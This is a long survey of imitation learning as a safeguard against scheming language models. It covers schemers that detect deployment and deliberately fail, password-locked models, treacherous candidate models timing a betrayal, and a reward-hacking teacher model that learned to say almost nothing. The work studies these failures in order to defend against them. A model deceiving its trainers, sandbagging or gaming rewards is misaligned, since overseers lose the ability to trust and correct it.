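A trained model responds to a given prefix in the same way whether the prefix comes up in training or in use. So if no prefix is more than c times as likely in use as in training, then

rate of bad behaviour in use ≤ c × rate of bad behaviour in training

c is the ratio that Spencer and colleagues used to measure covariate shift, applied here to deliberate misbehaviour instead of honest mistakes. If c is 1, the two rates are equal. But if the model trains on human text and makes a certain slip 100 times as often as people do, text with one such slip is about 100 times as likely in use as in training. A failure rate of 1 in 10 million in training could then become 1 in 100,000 in use. If people never make the slip, c is infinite, and good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour in use.

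The argument has several premises, and each can fail:

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator behaves acceptably | People make harmful choices, and the model copies them |
| Training removes the bad behaviour it meets | Removal takes many examples, or does not carry over to similar cases |
| Training tasks are a random sample of the tasks in use | The tasks change after training ends |
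| Prefixes in training resemble those in use | The model's own slips appear only in use |
| A few failures are tolerable | A single action does lasting harm |

Interleaving mainly affects whether the prefixes match. The claim that training quickly removes bad behaviour has some experimental support. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). On tasks with answers of about a hundred tokens, one to four demonstrations of good work seemed to remove most of the deliberate failure. But behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to remove than a tendency the model acquired in some other way.

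### Why long answers differ from short ones

*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, which Fabien Roger posted on the AI Alignment Forum in June 2024, presents Ryan Greenblatt's version of the argument. The essay assumes that a "schemer", a model with hidden bad intentions, knows how engineers train and use it but cannot imitate people perfectly even when it tries.

Greenblatt's easy case is a billion tasks with one-token answers, such as whether a piece of code contains a bug. People answer 10 million of them, chosen at random, and engineers train the model on those answers before using it on the other 990 million. The model reads only the task before it answers, so its input contains no earlier steps by anyone. Greenblatt expects at most a few deliberate failures in training before the tendency disappears. The model then handles 99 times as many tasks, so it would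 deliberately fail at most a few hundred, a rate Greenblatt puts at around 1 in 10 million.

Long answers are harder because a model trained only on complete human answers may recognise its own mistake partway through, and training doesn't constrain how it continues from there. A well-meaning model may just write worse after that point, but a schemer could deliberately fail in most of the 990 million answers.

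People could audit a sample of the answers, which would expose blatant failures. But an audit works only if the auditors can recognise a harmful answer. Much of the appeal of imitation is that it doesn't require this ability. The people who write the training answers only have to avoid giving harmful ones.

### Having people continue the model's text

One remedy is forward training, which uses a separate model for each word of the answer. For ten-word answers, each model would learn its word from a new set of a million tasks, in which people complete what the earlier models have written. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* estimates that each model would fail deliberately about once in a million tasks, so about 1 answer in 100,000 would contain a deliberate failure.

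This becomes useless for long answers. If T models share N human-answered tasks, each model trains on N/T of them, so by the same reasoning it fails at a rate of order T/N. An answer of T words then fails at a rate of order T²/N. With 10 million human-answered tasks and 1,000-word answers, roughly 1 answer in 10 fails.

The essay's practical method uses a single model:

1. People answer half of the training tasks in full, and engineers train the model on those answers.
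2. The model writes a full answer to a new task.
3. Engineers cut that answer into chunks of k words.
4. A person writes the next k words after each prefix, starting from the empty one.
5. Engineers train the model on the human chunks, then return to line 2 until they have used up the training tasks.

If the model writes 1,000 words and k is 200, people write continuations from the beginning and after 200, 400, 600 and 800 words.

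The method does not hide authorship, so after 600 words the model may well detect that a model wrote the text, but this no longer implies that the model is in use. If 5 million tasks supply chunks and 990 million arise in use, about 1 in 200 of the model-written prefixes of that length comes from training, whereas with cloning none does. That share is small, but in the easy case only 1 task in 100 came from training. More importantly, as with DAgger, a model that regularly misbehaved after such prefixes would get a higher training loss.

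A human-written chunk can still reveal to the model that it is in training. When the model predicts the 150th word of such a chunk, a person wrote the previous 149 words, whereas in use the model would have written them itself. The chunks must therefore be short enough that the model cannot confidently identify who wrote the latest one.

The essay suggests about 200 words for larger versions of the language models of 2024, sampled without making their word choices more predictable. That may be too long. 200 words would give odds of about 55 to 1 at the 0.02 nats per step of the earlier two-word example, but only about 1.5 to 1 at a tenth of that rate.

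Engineers could choose k by training classifiers to tell human chunks from model chunks, then shortening the chunks until the classifiers fail. The engineers know who wrote each chunk, so they can easily measure the classifiers' accuracy. Even if the classifiers fail, the model itself might still be able to tell the chunks apart, and measured recognition varies greatly with the model and the test.

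Truthful provenance labels would defeat the method if the model read them along with the human chunk, because the model could then tell that it was in training. This conflict disappears when the chunk is one word long (k = 1), which is DAgger with the learner always in control. The person's word is then a target but never enters the prefix, so everything before it could truthfully be labeled "model" in both training and use.

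Commenters on the essay identified the word-by-word method as forward training and the chunked method as nearly DAgger, and Roger agreed in notes he added. One commenter argued that the supposed new danger was ordinary covariate shift, since a model recognises its own text only when that text differs from the training data. A respondent agreed that the method is a small variation on DAgger, but said the danger is catastrophic only if the model both recognises the difference and is scheming.

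That distinction changes the choice of k. In ordinary imitation learning, a longer expert continuation gives a stronger guarantee that the learner matches the expert, but requires more actions from the expert. Here it also gives the model more evidence that a person is writing.

The essay's estimates for a billion tasks, with 1% of them used for training, are as follows:

| Type of answer | Method | Estimated rate of deliberate failure, at most |
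|---|---|---|
| One token | Ordinary cloning | About 1 in 10 million |
| Ten words | One model per word | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Long | Human chunks | About 1 in 10 million |

The last figure is explicitly a conjecture, and no experiment has confirmed any of the three. It assumes that training continues until the model settles, that the model cannot distinguish its own text from that of the previous round's model, and that a correction at one point in an answer carries over to other points. Without this last assumption, each position would need its own corrections, as in the word-by-word method.

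### Cost, quality and rare failures

The essay's guess is that human chunks would cost less than ten times as much as one complete human answer. A simple count supports this for answers of moderate length. Suppose a person has to write the whole rest of the answer to produce each good chunk, and only the beginning is kept. For an answer of n chunks, this takes (n + 1)/2 times as much writing as one full answer. The ratio is 3 for a 1,000-word answer in 200-word chunks, and it reaches 10 at 3,800 words. Engineers could reduce the cost by requesting continuations at only a few randomly chosen prefixes.

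The budget still matters, but less, if a stronger model can replace the person. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies how to allocate a fixed amount of teacher computation when the teacher continues a language agent's partial runs. One existing method has the teacher finish each run and keeps only the successes. Short continuations, which the paper's title favours, would also suit the safety argument, though the paper's aim is efficient training. For safety, a stronger model is a worse demonstrator than a person, because engineers would have to trust that it is not itself scheming.

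Human text may also make the model less capable. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a 2026 post on training models with text they did not write, reports that such training often reduces capabilities substantially. It tentatively suggests that the model has to adopt a style of reasoning it uses badly. A little further training in the original style, on unrelated data, recovered most of the performance. Engineers using this repair in a safety method would need to check that it did not also bring back the behaviour they had trained away.

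*How will we do SFT on models with opaque reasoning?*, posted in February 2026, raises the related concern that a model might treat continuing other authors' text as a separate case from continuing its own, so that training on one would not carry over to the other. The post suggests training on lightly edited versions of the model's own output, which would keep nearly all of the text in the model's style. Editing also takes less work than writing from scratch. But editors can remove only the faults they notice, so editing gives up some of imitation's advantage over auditing.

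Even perfect indistinguishability limits only the frequency of failures, not their severity. A rate of 1 in 10 million still allows about 99 deliberate failures in 990 million answers. A behaviour that occurs once in 100 million answers would probably not appear in 10 million training tasks, yet it would occur about ten times in use. The essay therefore assumes that a model cannot cause a catastrophe with only a few actions, and suggests extra training on high-risk tasks. An agent with access to a power grid would need other safeguards.

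Pure imitation may also be too weak to compete. Roger accepts that developers may need reinforcement learning, which can discover strategies that no demonstrator used. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) adds that imitation cannot teach a model to keep learning over long periods as people do. If a program kept the model learning by repeatedly collecting data and retraining it, the new learning would come from that program, and the argument for safe imitation would not cover it.

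### Meeting halfway

Chunked continuation leaves the human's text as it is. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposes that the demonstrator should also try to resemble the model. A person and a model each perform a task, and a discriminator guesses which attempt is the person's. The model learns to look human, while the person tries to look like the model as far as possible while always completing the task.

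A companion post, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, gives the example of a video game in which people sometimes collect a star and the model cannot learn to. The discriminator may learn to classify anyone who collects a star as human. A model trained to satisfy that rule would try to collect stars and score badly, even if it could have scored as well as a person in other ways. So the person stops collecting stars, and the discriminator must rely on another difference.

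If this process succeeds, the model learns what Christiano calls the "intersection" of the two parties' abilities, meaning the tasks that both can do in ways the discriminator cannot tell apart. This can be much less than either can do alone. For example, if a person can move only by walking and a robot only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. AI assistants can enlarge the intersection. In the game, a person could give the demonstration through shared control, telling an AI-controlled character which point to move to, so that the resulting path looked less distinctively human.

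Random checks extend the scheme into deployment. Most of the model's actions go ahead, but at random moments, or when another system detects a possible error, the program pauses before the action takes place. The person studies the situation without seeing the model's choice, consults the discriminator about which actions would look like the model's, and chooses one. The discriminator then sees both actions and guesses which is the model's. The model loses a point if the guess is correct and gains one if it is wrong.

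The model must choose before it knows whether a check will follow, so it does best by treating every decision as one that counts. The checks also cover states that the model reached through its own earlier steps, which is the main benefit of DAgger. This reasoning still holds if suspicious actions get extra checks, as long as every decision keeps some chance of a random check.

However, a human who adapts by dropping every habit that the model cannot copy may also drop the judgement that made the demonstrations valuable. Roger's essay allows people to write more like the model, and even to make the same kinds of mistakes, but only where they are confident that the difference is harmless. Christiano also requires the person to understand what the discriminator has learned. That is easy when it has learned a rule about stars, but could be very hard when it is a large network judging a long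 report.

A commenter on Roger's essay suggested having a separate model rewrite both human and model text, preserving the meaning, until a discriminator could not tell the sources apart. In use, engineers would occasionally replace the original model's text with a rewritten version, so unusually predictable words would no longer be a sign that the model was reading its own text.

Rewriting could remove quirks of style, but a false date or a wrong factor is part of the meaning. Leaving the error in still identifies the model as the author, while correcting it means the model no longer trains on the prefixes it will produce. In code, a small change of wording can also stop a program from working. Chunked continuation is more robust because it still works when the model recognises its earlier text.

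### When the closest imitation is failure

Christiano's own objection applies to any scheme that rewards a model for being hard to distinguish from a person. In *Against mimicry*, a person takes about 3 seconds to stack blocks and succeeds in 95% of trials, while in the rest the pile collapses. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as a person does.

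Suppose the two kinds of collapse look identical. The robot's options then compare as follows:

| What the robot does | Largest possible overlap with the person's behaviour | Accuracy of the best detector after one trial |
|---|---|---|
| Always knocks the blocks over | 5% | 97.5% |
| Always stacks them in 10 seconds | 0% | 100% |

By this measure, the robot should fail every time. The KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's also favours failure. It is about 3 nats if the robot always fails, but infinite if the robot stacks the blocks slowly, because the person never does that. Yet anyone training the robot would want it to stack the blocks slowly. Christiano concludes that imitation does not really guarantee that a model "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that people should not want such a guarantee.

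The objection applies only if the model cannot copy the successful behaviour. Better hardware or more training could remove that limit in this case, but a model is unlikely to match people in every respect on any complicated task. An engineer could also use a measure that counts slow stacking as closer to fast stacking than to a collapse. Someone would then have to specify which differences matter, and people often use imitation because they cannot specify this.

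Meeting halfway solves this example more naturally. The person could slow down and stack the blocks in 10 seconds, which gives the robot a success it can copy. This works because the person knows what the task is for. The discriminator only tests whether the person's and the robot's behavior can be told apart, so they could pass equally well by both learning to knock the blocks over. Christiano therefore requires the person always to succeed.

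### Would an imitator misbehave at all?

The methods above address a model that already has bad intentions, or at least might. Researchers disagree about whether imitation could produce one.

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that imitation learning could be unsafe. Human decisions involve planning, so a model that imitates them well will probably learn to plan too, though it is unlikely to plan exactly as people do. People plan over limited periods and for limited ends, and a model might learn a simpler kind of planning without those limits. It could then pursue its aims in dangerous ways that no demonstrator would consider. Krueger is very uncertain how much this matters, and notes that errors in imitation may be fairly harmless.

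In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to this and five other arguments that imitators could cause human extinction. They mainly argue that an advanced imitator should imitate well, and that a model that gained total control over humanity and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, since no human has ever gained such control.

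They argue, against Krueger, that a model capable of taking over the world should also be able to distinguish human planning from unlimited planning. People never plan without limits, so the data are evidence against the hypothesis of unlimited planning. A model that planned like a person in most situations and without limits in a few would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data.

This is persuasive for a learner that has fitted its data well. It is less persuasive for a learner partway through training, which may learn to plan before it learns how people restrain their plans. Human history is also weak evidence about what a person would do with the power to control everyone else, since nobody has had that power.

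Cohen and Hutter also discuss deceptive alignment, an idea that Hubinger and colleagues developed in 2019. A deceptively aligned part of a network has its own goals and imitates people during training so that training will not change them. Cohen and Hutter object that an imitation task gives such a part no reason to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next update to the network. They also argue that its only useful function in training would be to approve the human behaviour that the rest of the network had computed. A constant "yes" could do the same, so training should gradually remove the part or replace it. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design.

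In the "yes" argument, if humans wrote all the training prefixes, a network that always outputs "yes" and one that outputs "yes" only after human text fit the data equally well. Cohen and Hutter's case then relies on training to favour the simpler network. If the data also include human continuations of the model's own text, the second network makes worse predictions and training penalises it directly. Someone convinced by Cohen and Hutter could still see such data as an inexpensive safeguard in short tasks, though perhaps not if they cost ten times as much.

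Their conclusion covers pure imitators, which leading language models no longer are. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as reinforcement learners with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a predictive base model. The paper shows that this penalty can fail to control a capable agent when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy.

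Roger's essay identifies a further weakness if the base model might itself be a schemer. The base model has to assign probabilities to text that the reinforcement learner wrote, which may look nothing like human writing. If it has trained only on human prefixes, behaving well on those does not guarantee that it will assign sensible probabilities to the reinforcement learner's text. People could write continuations of that text for the base model to train on. But the text is easy to recognise, so the human chunks would have to be much shorter than 200 words, and the data would cost more to collect.

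## An imitator that asks for help and records who acted

Human chunks and random checks are meant to stop a model from behaving well only during training. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, removes the boundary between training and use. The imitator and its demonstrator share a single run that never ends or restarts. When the imitator is unsure what the demonstrator would do, it may ask the demonstrator to act. A log records who took each step, and the imitator learns only from the demonstrator's steps.

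One of their examples is a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a client relationship after a bad message, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients might need.

### How the imitator chooses

The log for step t contains an action, an observation and a flag qₜ, which is 1 if the demonstrator chose the action and 0 if the imitator did. The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each giving a probability for every action after any history. The list can be infinite and could, for instance, include every program that computes a policy, with more weight on shorter programs.

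Each model π starts with a prior weight w(π), which changes by Bayes' rule:

w(π | history) ∝ w(π) × the product of π(aₖ | hₖ) over all steps k where qₖ = 1

Here hₖ is the history before step k and aₖ the action taken there. The imitator's own actions drop out, as they should for a learner that treats them as interventions. At each step, the imitator then does the following:

1. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
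2. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it.
3. With the leftover probability, θ, ask the demonstrator to act.

Engineers choose a small number α. A smaller α keeps more models (up to 1/α of them), which makes the imitator more cautious and more likely to ask for help.

For example, suppose a car can go left or right around an obstacle, α is 0.01, and two models of the driver are equally likely. Model A is correct.

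| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator takes it unaided | Driver takes it when asked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 70% | 50% | 50% | 14% | 64% |
| Right | 30% | 50% | 30% | 6% | 36% |

The imitator's own probabilities add up to 80%, so it asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If it asks and the driver goes left, the weight on model A rises from 50% to 58%. If the imitator goes left unaided, the weights stay the same.

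Model B drops out when its weight falls below 1%. If evidence accumulates at the average rate, that takes about 56 of the driver's actions, or 280 steps in all. The imitator then follows model A alone and stops asking for help. If model A dropped out instead, the mistake would be permanent, because the imitator would stop asking and so never update its weights again.

### What the theorems guarantee

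The first theorem limits how often the imitator asks. Let |A| be the number of actions and w(π*) the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. Over the whole endless run,

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ S, where S = |A| α⁻³ (24/w(π*) + 12)

The imitator may ask infinitely often, but its requests must become rare. An asking probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and lead to about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million. The theorem uses the cube of the asking probability θ because the imitator learns only when it asks. If it saw the demonstrator act at every step, the sum of squares would be finite, but it sees an action only with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ.

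The limit is very loose. In the two-model example, S is 120 million, which would allow 15 billion steps with a 20% chance of asking, though about 280 such steps should be enough. Since α must be smaller than w(π*) for the other results to hold, S grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w(π*). Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether a better limit is possible.

The second theorem concerns whether the true model stays among the kept ones:

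P(the true model is kept at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w(π*)

In the example, this probability is at least 1 − 0.01/0.5, or 98%. This bound holds because the reciprocal of the true model's weight never rises on average when the demonstrator acts. The reciprocal starts at 1/w(π*), so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w(π*). Similar reasoning limits the false alarms of the chess detector described earlier.

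As long as the true model is kept, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action unaided than the demonstrator would be to take it. Requests for help can still raise the action's total probability, as they do for going right in the table, from 30% to 36%, but by at most a factor of 1 + θ at any step. If the asking probability were 10% at ten steps and zero at all others, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator would have at most a 2.6-in-a-million chance under the imitator (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

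The third result, which Cohen and colleagues regard as their main one, extends this to any event in the first t steps. It has to allow for the possibility that the event happens only in unusual runs where the imitator keeps asking for a long time. Let p be the event's probability if the demonstrator takes every step, and q the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge and the true model kept throughout. For very small p, the limit is roughly

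q ≤ t²S / (log 1/p)³

So as p approaches zero, q does too, but extremely slowly. For 100 steps of the two-model example, the theorem's upper bound on q falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰. A cruder calculation gives a much tighter bound in that example. The asking probability never exceeds 20%, so q is at most 1.2¹⁰⁰ (about 83 million) times p. The theorem matters because it covers any environment without restarts, however bad the event, but its bound is too loose to certify a real system.

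### A travel agent with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a small simulated task. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four features each time, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three clients and four features, there are 12 such probabilities, and so 3^12 = 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client quits if the recommendations so far are over 100 times more likely under some other set of preferences than under the client's own.

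With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, with a standard deviation of 53 over 20 runs. No client quit in any run. A client wanted a recommendation at about three eighths of the steps, so the agent handled about 4% of the requests.

The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps. For one combination of features, the best-supported model gave a probability of 22% and the other models it had kept gave between 11% and 44%, so the imitator used the lowest, 11%.

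This test was easy because the true model was on the list by design. Requests also arrived at random regardless of what the imitator had recommended, so its mistakes could not lead it into unfamiliar situations. The test still shows that the algorithm can do far better than its theorems guarantee, since S here is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

### When the world reacts to who acted

The result on unlikely events requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness. An environment or demonstrator is fair if its responses depend on the actions and observations so far but not on the flags. For example, a driver is fair if they steer back from the verge after the model has drifted there, because they are responding to the car's position, but not if they brake harder because they distrust the model.

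Suppose a client has a 0.1% chance of leaving after each message from a person, but a 5% chance after an identical message marked as automated. Over 100 messages, the person loses the client about 10% of the time. An imitator that writes exactly the same messages, marked as automated, loses the client more than 99% of the time. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear what imitation achieves in such an environment.

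An unfair demonstrator causes a subtler problem. After an hour of watching the model drive, a person may stop paying attention and answer requests carelessly. The theorems on asking and on keeping the true model still apply, so the imitator can learn to predict this person accurately. But it learns the habits of an inattentive supervisor, and the safety record of someone who drove the whole way is weak evidence that the imitator will drive safely.

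The definition also excludes many demonstrators with private knowledge, as in the box game, where the chance of finding a prize depends on who opened the box. The strongest theorem therefore does not cover the cases where a provenance label is most useful.

Where fairness holds, the true model doesn't use the flags that record who acted. Engineers could then hide the flags from every candidate model and use the log only to decide which steps count as evidence. A candidate could still infer from style or mistakes who acted.

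### Models that wait for the right moment

Cohen presented the work in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post that started a long debate. Inner alignment is the problem of preventing a training process from selecting a model with goals of its own. One of the candidate models might be deceptively aligned, meaning that it predicts the demonstrator perfectly until a false prediction would serve its goals. Commenters called such models treacherous.

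In Cohen's design, the true model can block such a plan. If the true model gives the harmful action zero probability, so does the imitator. The disagreement between the true model and the treacherous one makes the imitator ask for help, and the demonstrator's answer is evidence against the treacherous model.

One commenter showed how this protection depends on α. In the commenter's example, there are 10 billion equally weighted models, and all except the true one are treacherous and would try to kill the demonstrator at the same moment. If α is 1 in 10,000, the imitator keeps only 10,000 models, and the true one is almost certainly not among them. The kept models then agree on the attack, so the imitator does not ask for help. An α below 1 in 10 billion would keep every model and prevent this, but the proven limit on requests would be enormous.

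### How many requests would it take?

Paul Christiano objected that the number of requests could be unmanageable even in theory. His example has N models, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At every decision, one model disagrees with all the others, and at one of the decisions that model is the correct one. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask for help about N times. If the models start out equally likely, N equals 1/w(π*), where w(π*) is the correct model's prior weight. Christiano thought that a correct model of a person would probably have a prior weight below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which would mean more than 2 to the power of 10¹⁴ requests.

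Cohen accepted the example as a worst case but thought it unrealistic, because early observations would quickly rule out most wrong models. He guessed that at least half the models with more prior weight than the true one would mispredict a single ordinary paragraph. The phase with many requests for help would begin only when all the remaining rivals could predict well. The number of requests would then depend on the ratio of the treacherous models' total weight to the true model's weight.

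They disagreed about the size of that ratio. Christiano said that if models take a trillion bits to describe, an honest one could easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. Cohen expected honest models to be simpler, because a treacherous model must compute the truth and also when to deviate from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than a program it generates and runs. A short treacherous program might generate a model of a person that would take far more bits to write down directly.

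Abram Demski makes a similar criticism in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). He calls it "exactly wrong" to claim that a model with its own goals must be more complex than one without, because nobody knows how to prove this. These replies mean that Cohen's argument isn't a proof, but they don't show that the ratio is large.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous models would betray. These models require the most requests if each betrays at a different moment, because each betrayal then takes a separate request to stop. Cohen argued that they have no reason to spread out, since each gains most by betraying when a false prediction has the greatest effect, and exhausting the demonstrator's patience would mainly help the others. Christiano answered that a model should avoid any moment when a request is likely. If people will answer only a billion requests and there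 are 2 billion competent treacherous models, some of the best 2 billion opportunities must have at most a 50% chance of a request. Cohen objected that the models' predictions come first, and a betrayal itself triggers the request. That is true while the imitator keeps the true model and people keep answering, but Christiano's example assumes that people eventually stop answering.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a rule that needs fewer requests for help in a simpler setting with two actions and models that make definite predictions. Let δ be a known lower limit on the true model's prior weight, and ε an upper limit on the treacherous models' total weight. The imitator first discards every model whose prior weight is below δ, then discards any model that makes a wrong prediction. It takes an action if all the remaining models predict it, or if those that predict it outweigh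 the others by more than ε. Otherwise it asks for help.

An action that leads by more than ε would still win if every treacherous model were removed. At first, each request roughly halves the remaining weight. Once that weight is close to ε, each request removes at least one model with a weight of at least δ. The total number of requests is therefore of order log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 1% and δ is one in a million, that is about 7 requests in the first phase and 10,000 in the second.

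Christiano agreed that this settled the question for such models and expected a total on the order of (ε/δ)² for people who act partly at random. But ε/δ is close to the ratio he had disputed with Cohen, and he still thought it might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also questioned whether waiting for help is safe if many AI systems stop to ask at the same time.

Kosoy pointed out a danger that no choice of α would remove. A person's keystroke and a computer's output are physically different events even when the log records the same action, and a treacherous model might exploit the difference. It might also influence the world through side effects of its computation, such as its use of the hardware, without making any false prediction.

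### If the demonstrator is not on the list

All the theorems assume that one candidate model is exactly right. If all the models the imitator keeps make the same mistake, they agree, so the imitator makes that mistake without asking for help. Cohen pointed out that the imitator can be a bigger program than the person it models, so it avoids the problem of fitting a model of the whole world inside a part of that world. But Cohen and colleagues concede in their paper that a computer model will always differ somewhat from a real demonstrator. They think a close approximation might be enough but have not proved it. Kosoy hoped to deal with the problem through infra-Bayesianism, a theory she was developing for reasoning when no hypothesis is exactly right.

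Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. He withdrew the objection after another commenter explained that the Bayesian reasoner represented the training process, which selects among models. His remaining concern was that neural-network training finds one model that is easy to reach and does not keep a ranked list of models.

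Engineers could rely on disagreement among several networks, as EnsembleDAgger does. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to make the same mistakes. Cohen agreed that they could share errors and said he claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

### Later theory

In a later paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that without some assumption about the demonstrator, an algorithm either keeps asking for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the demonstrator's policy belongs to a class that could be learned if mistakes were harmless, both the rate of asking and the extra risk of catastrophe can approach zero.

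*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to earning rewards in a run without restarts. The agent acts unaided only if the demonstrator has recommended the same action in a similar situation. Otherwise it asks for help and records the situation with the demonstrator's answer. It never records its own unaided actions. The agent's average reward per step approaches the demonstrator's, and its requests become rarer.

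The proof assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is about as safe in a similar one. For example, the same action should carry similar risks for a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. The number of requests in T steps can grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps could require about 32,000 requests with one measurement and about 530,000 with ten. For a camera image with thousands of pixels, the theorem would allow a request at nearly every step.

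Cohen's imitator may also help to control reinforcement learning, where a KL penalty can fail if the base model is an ordinary Bayesian imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues trace the failure to new situations, where such an imitator can't rule out actions that people would never take and so gives them some probability. If it gives such an action a probability of 1 in 22,000, an agent can take that action every time with a KL divergence of only 10 nats.

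They saw something similar when they trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive replies from a simulated student. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the model learned to say almost nothing, because an empty reply still received half the maximum reward.

The asking imitator would close this loophole. As long as it keeps the true model, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent that stays within a KL limit of the imitator also stays within that limit of the demonstrator. Under any finite limit, the agent can't take an action that people would never take. However, the agent must sometimes stop and ask for help, and nobody knows how to approximate the imitator with a practical amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues see a group of models as a possible first step, but they are reluctant to recommend one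 where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.
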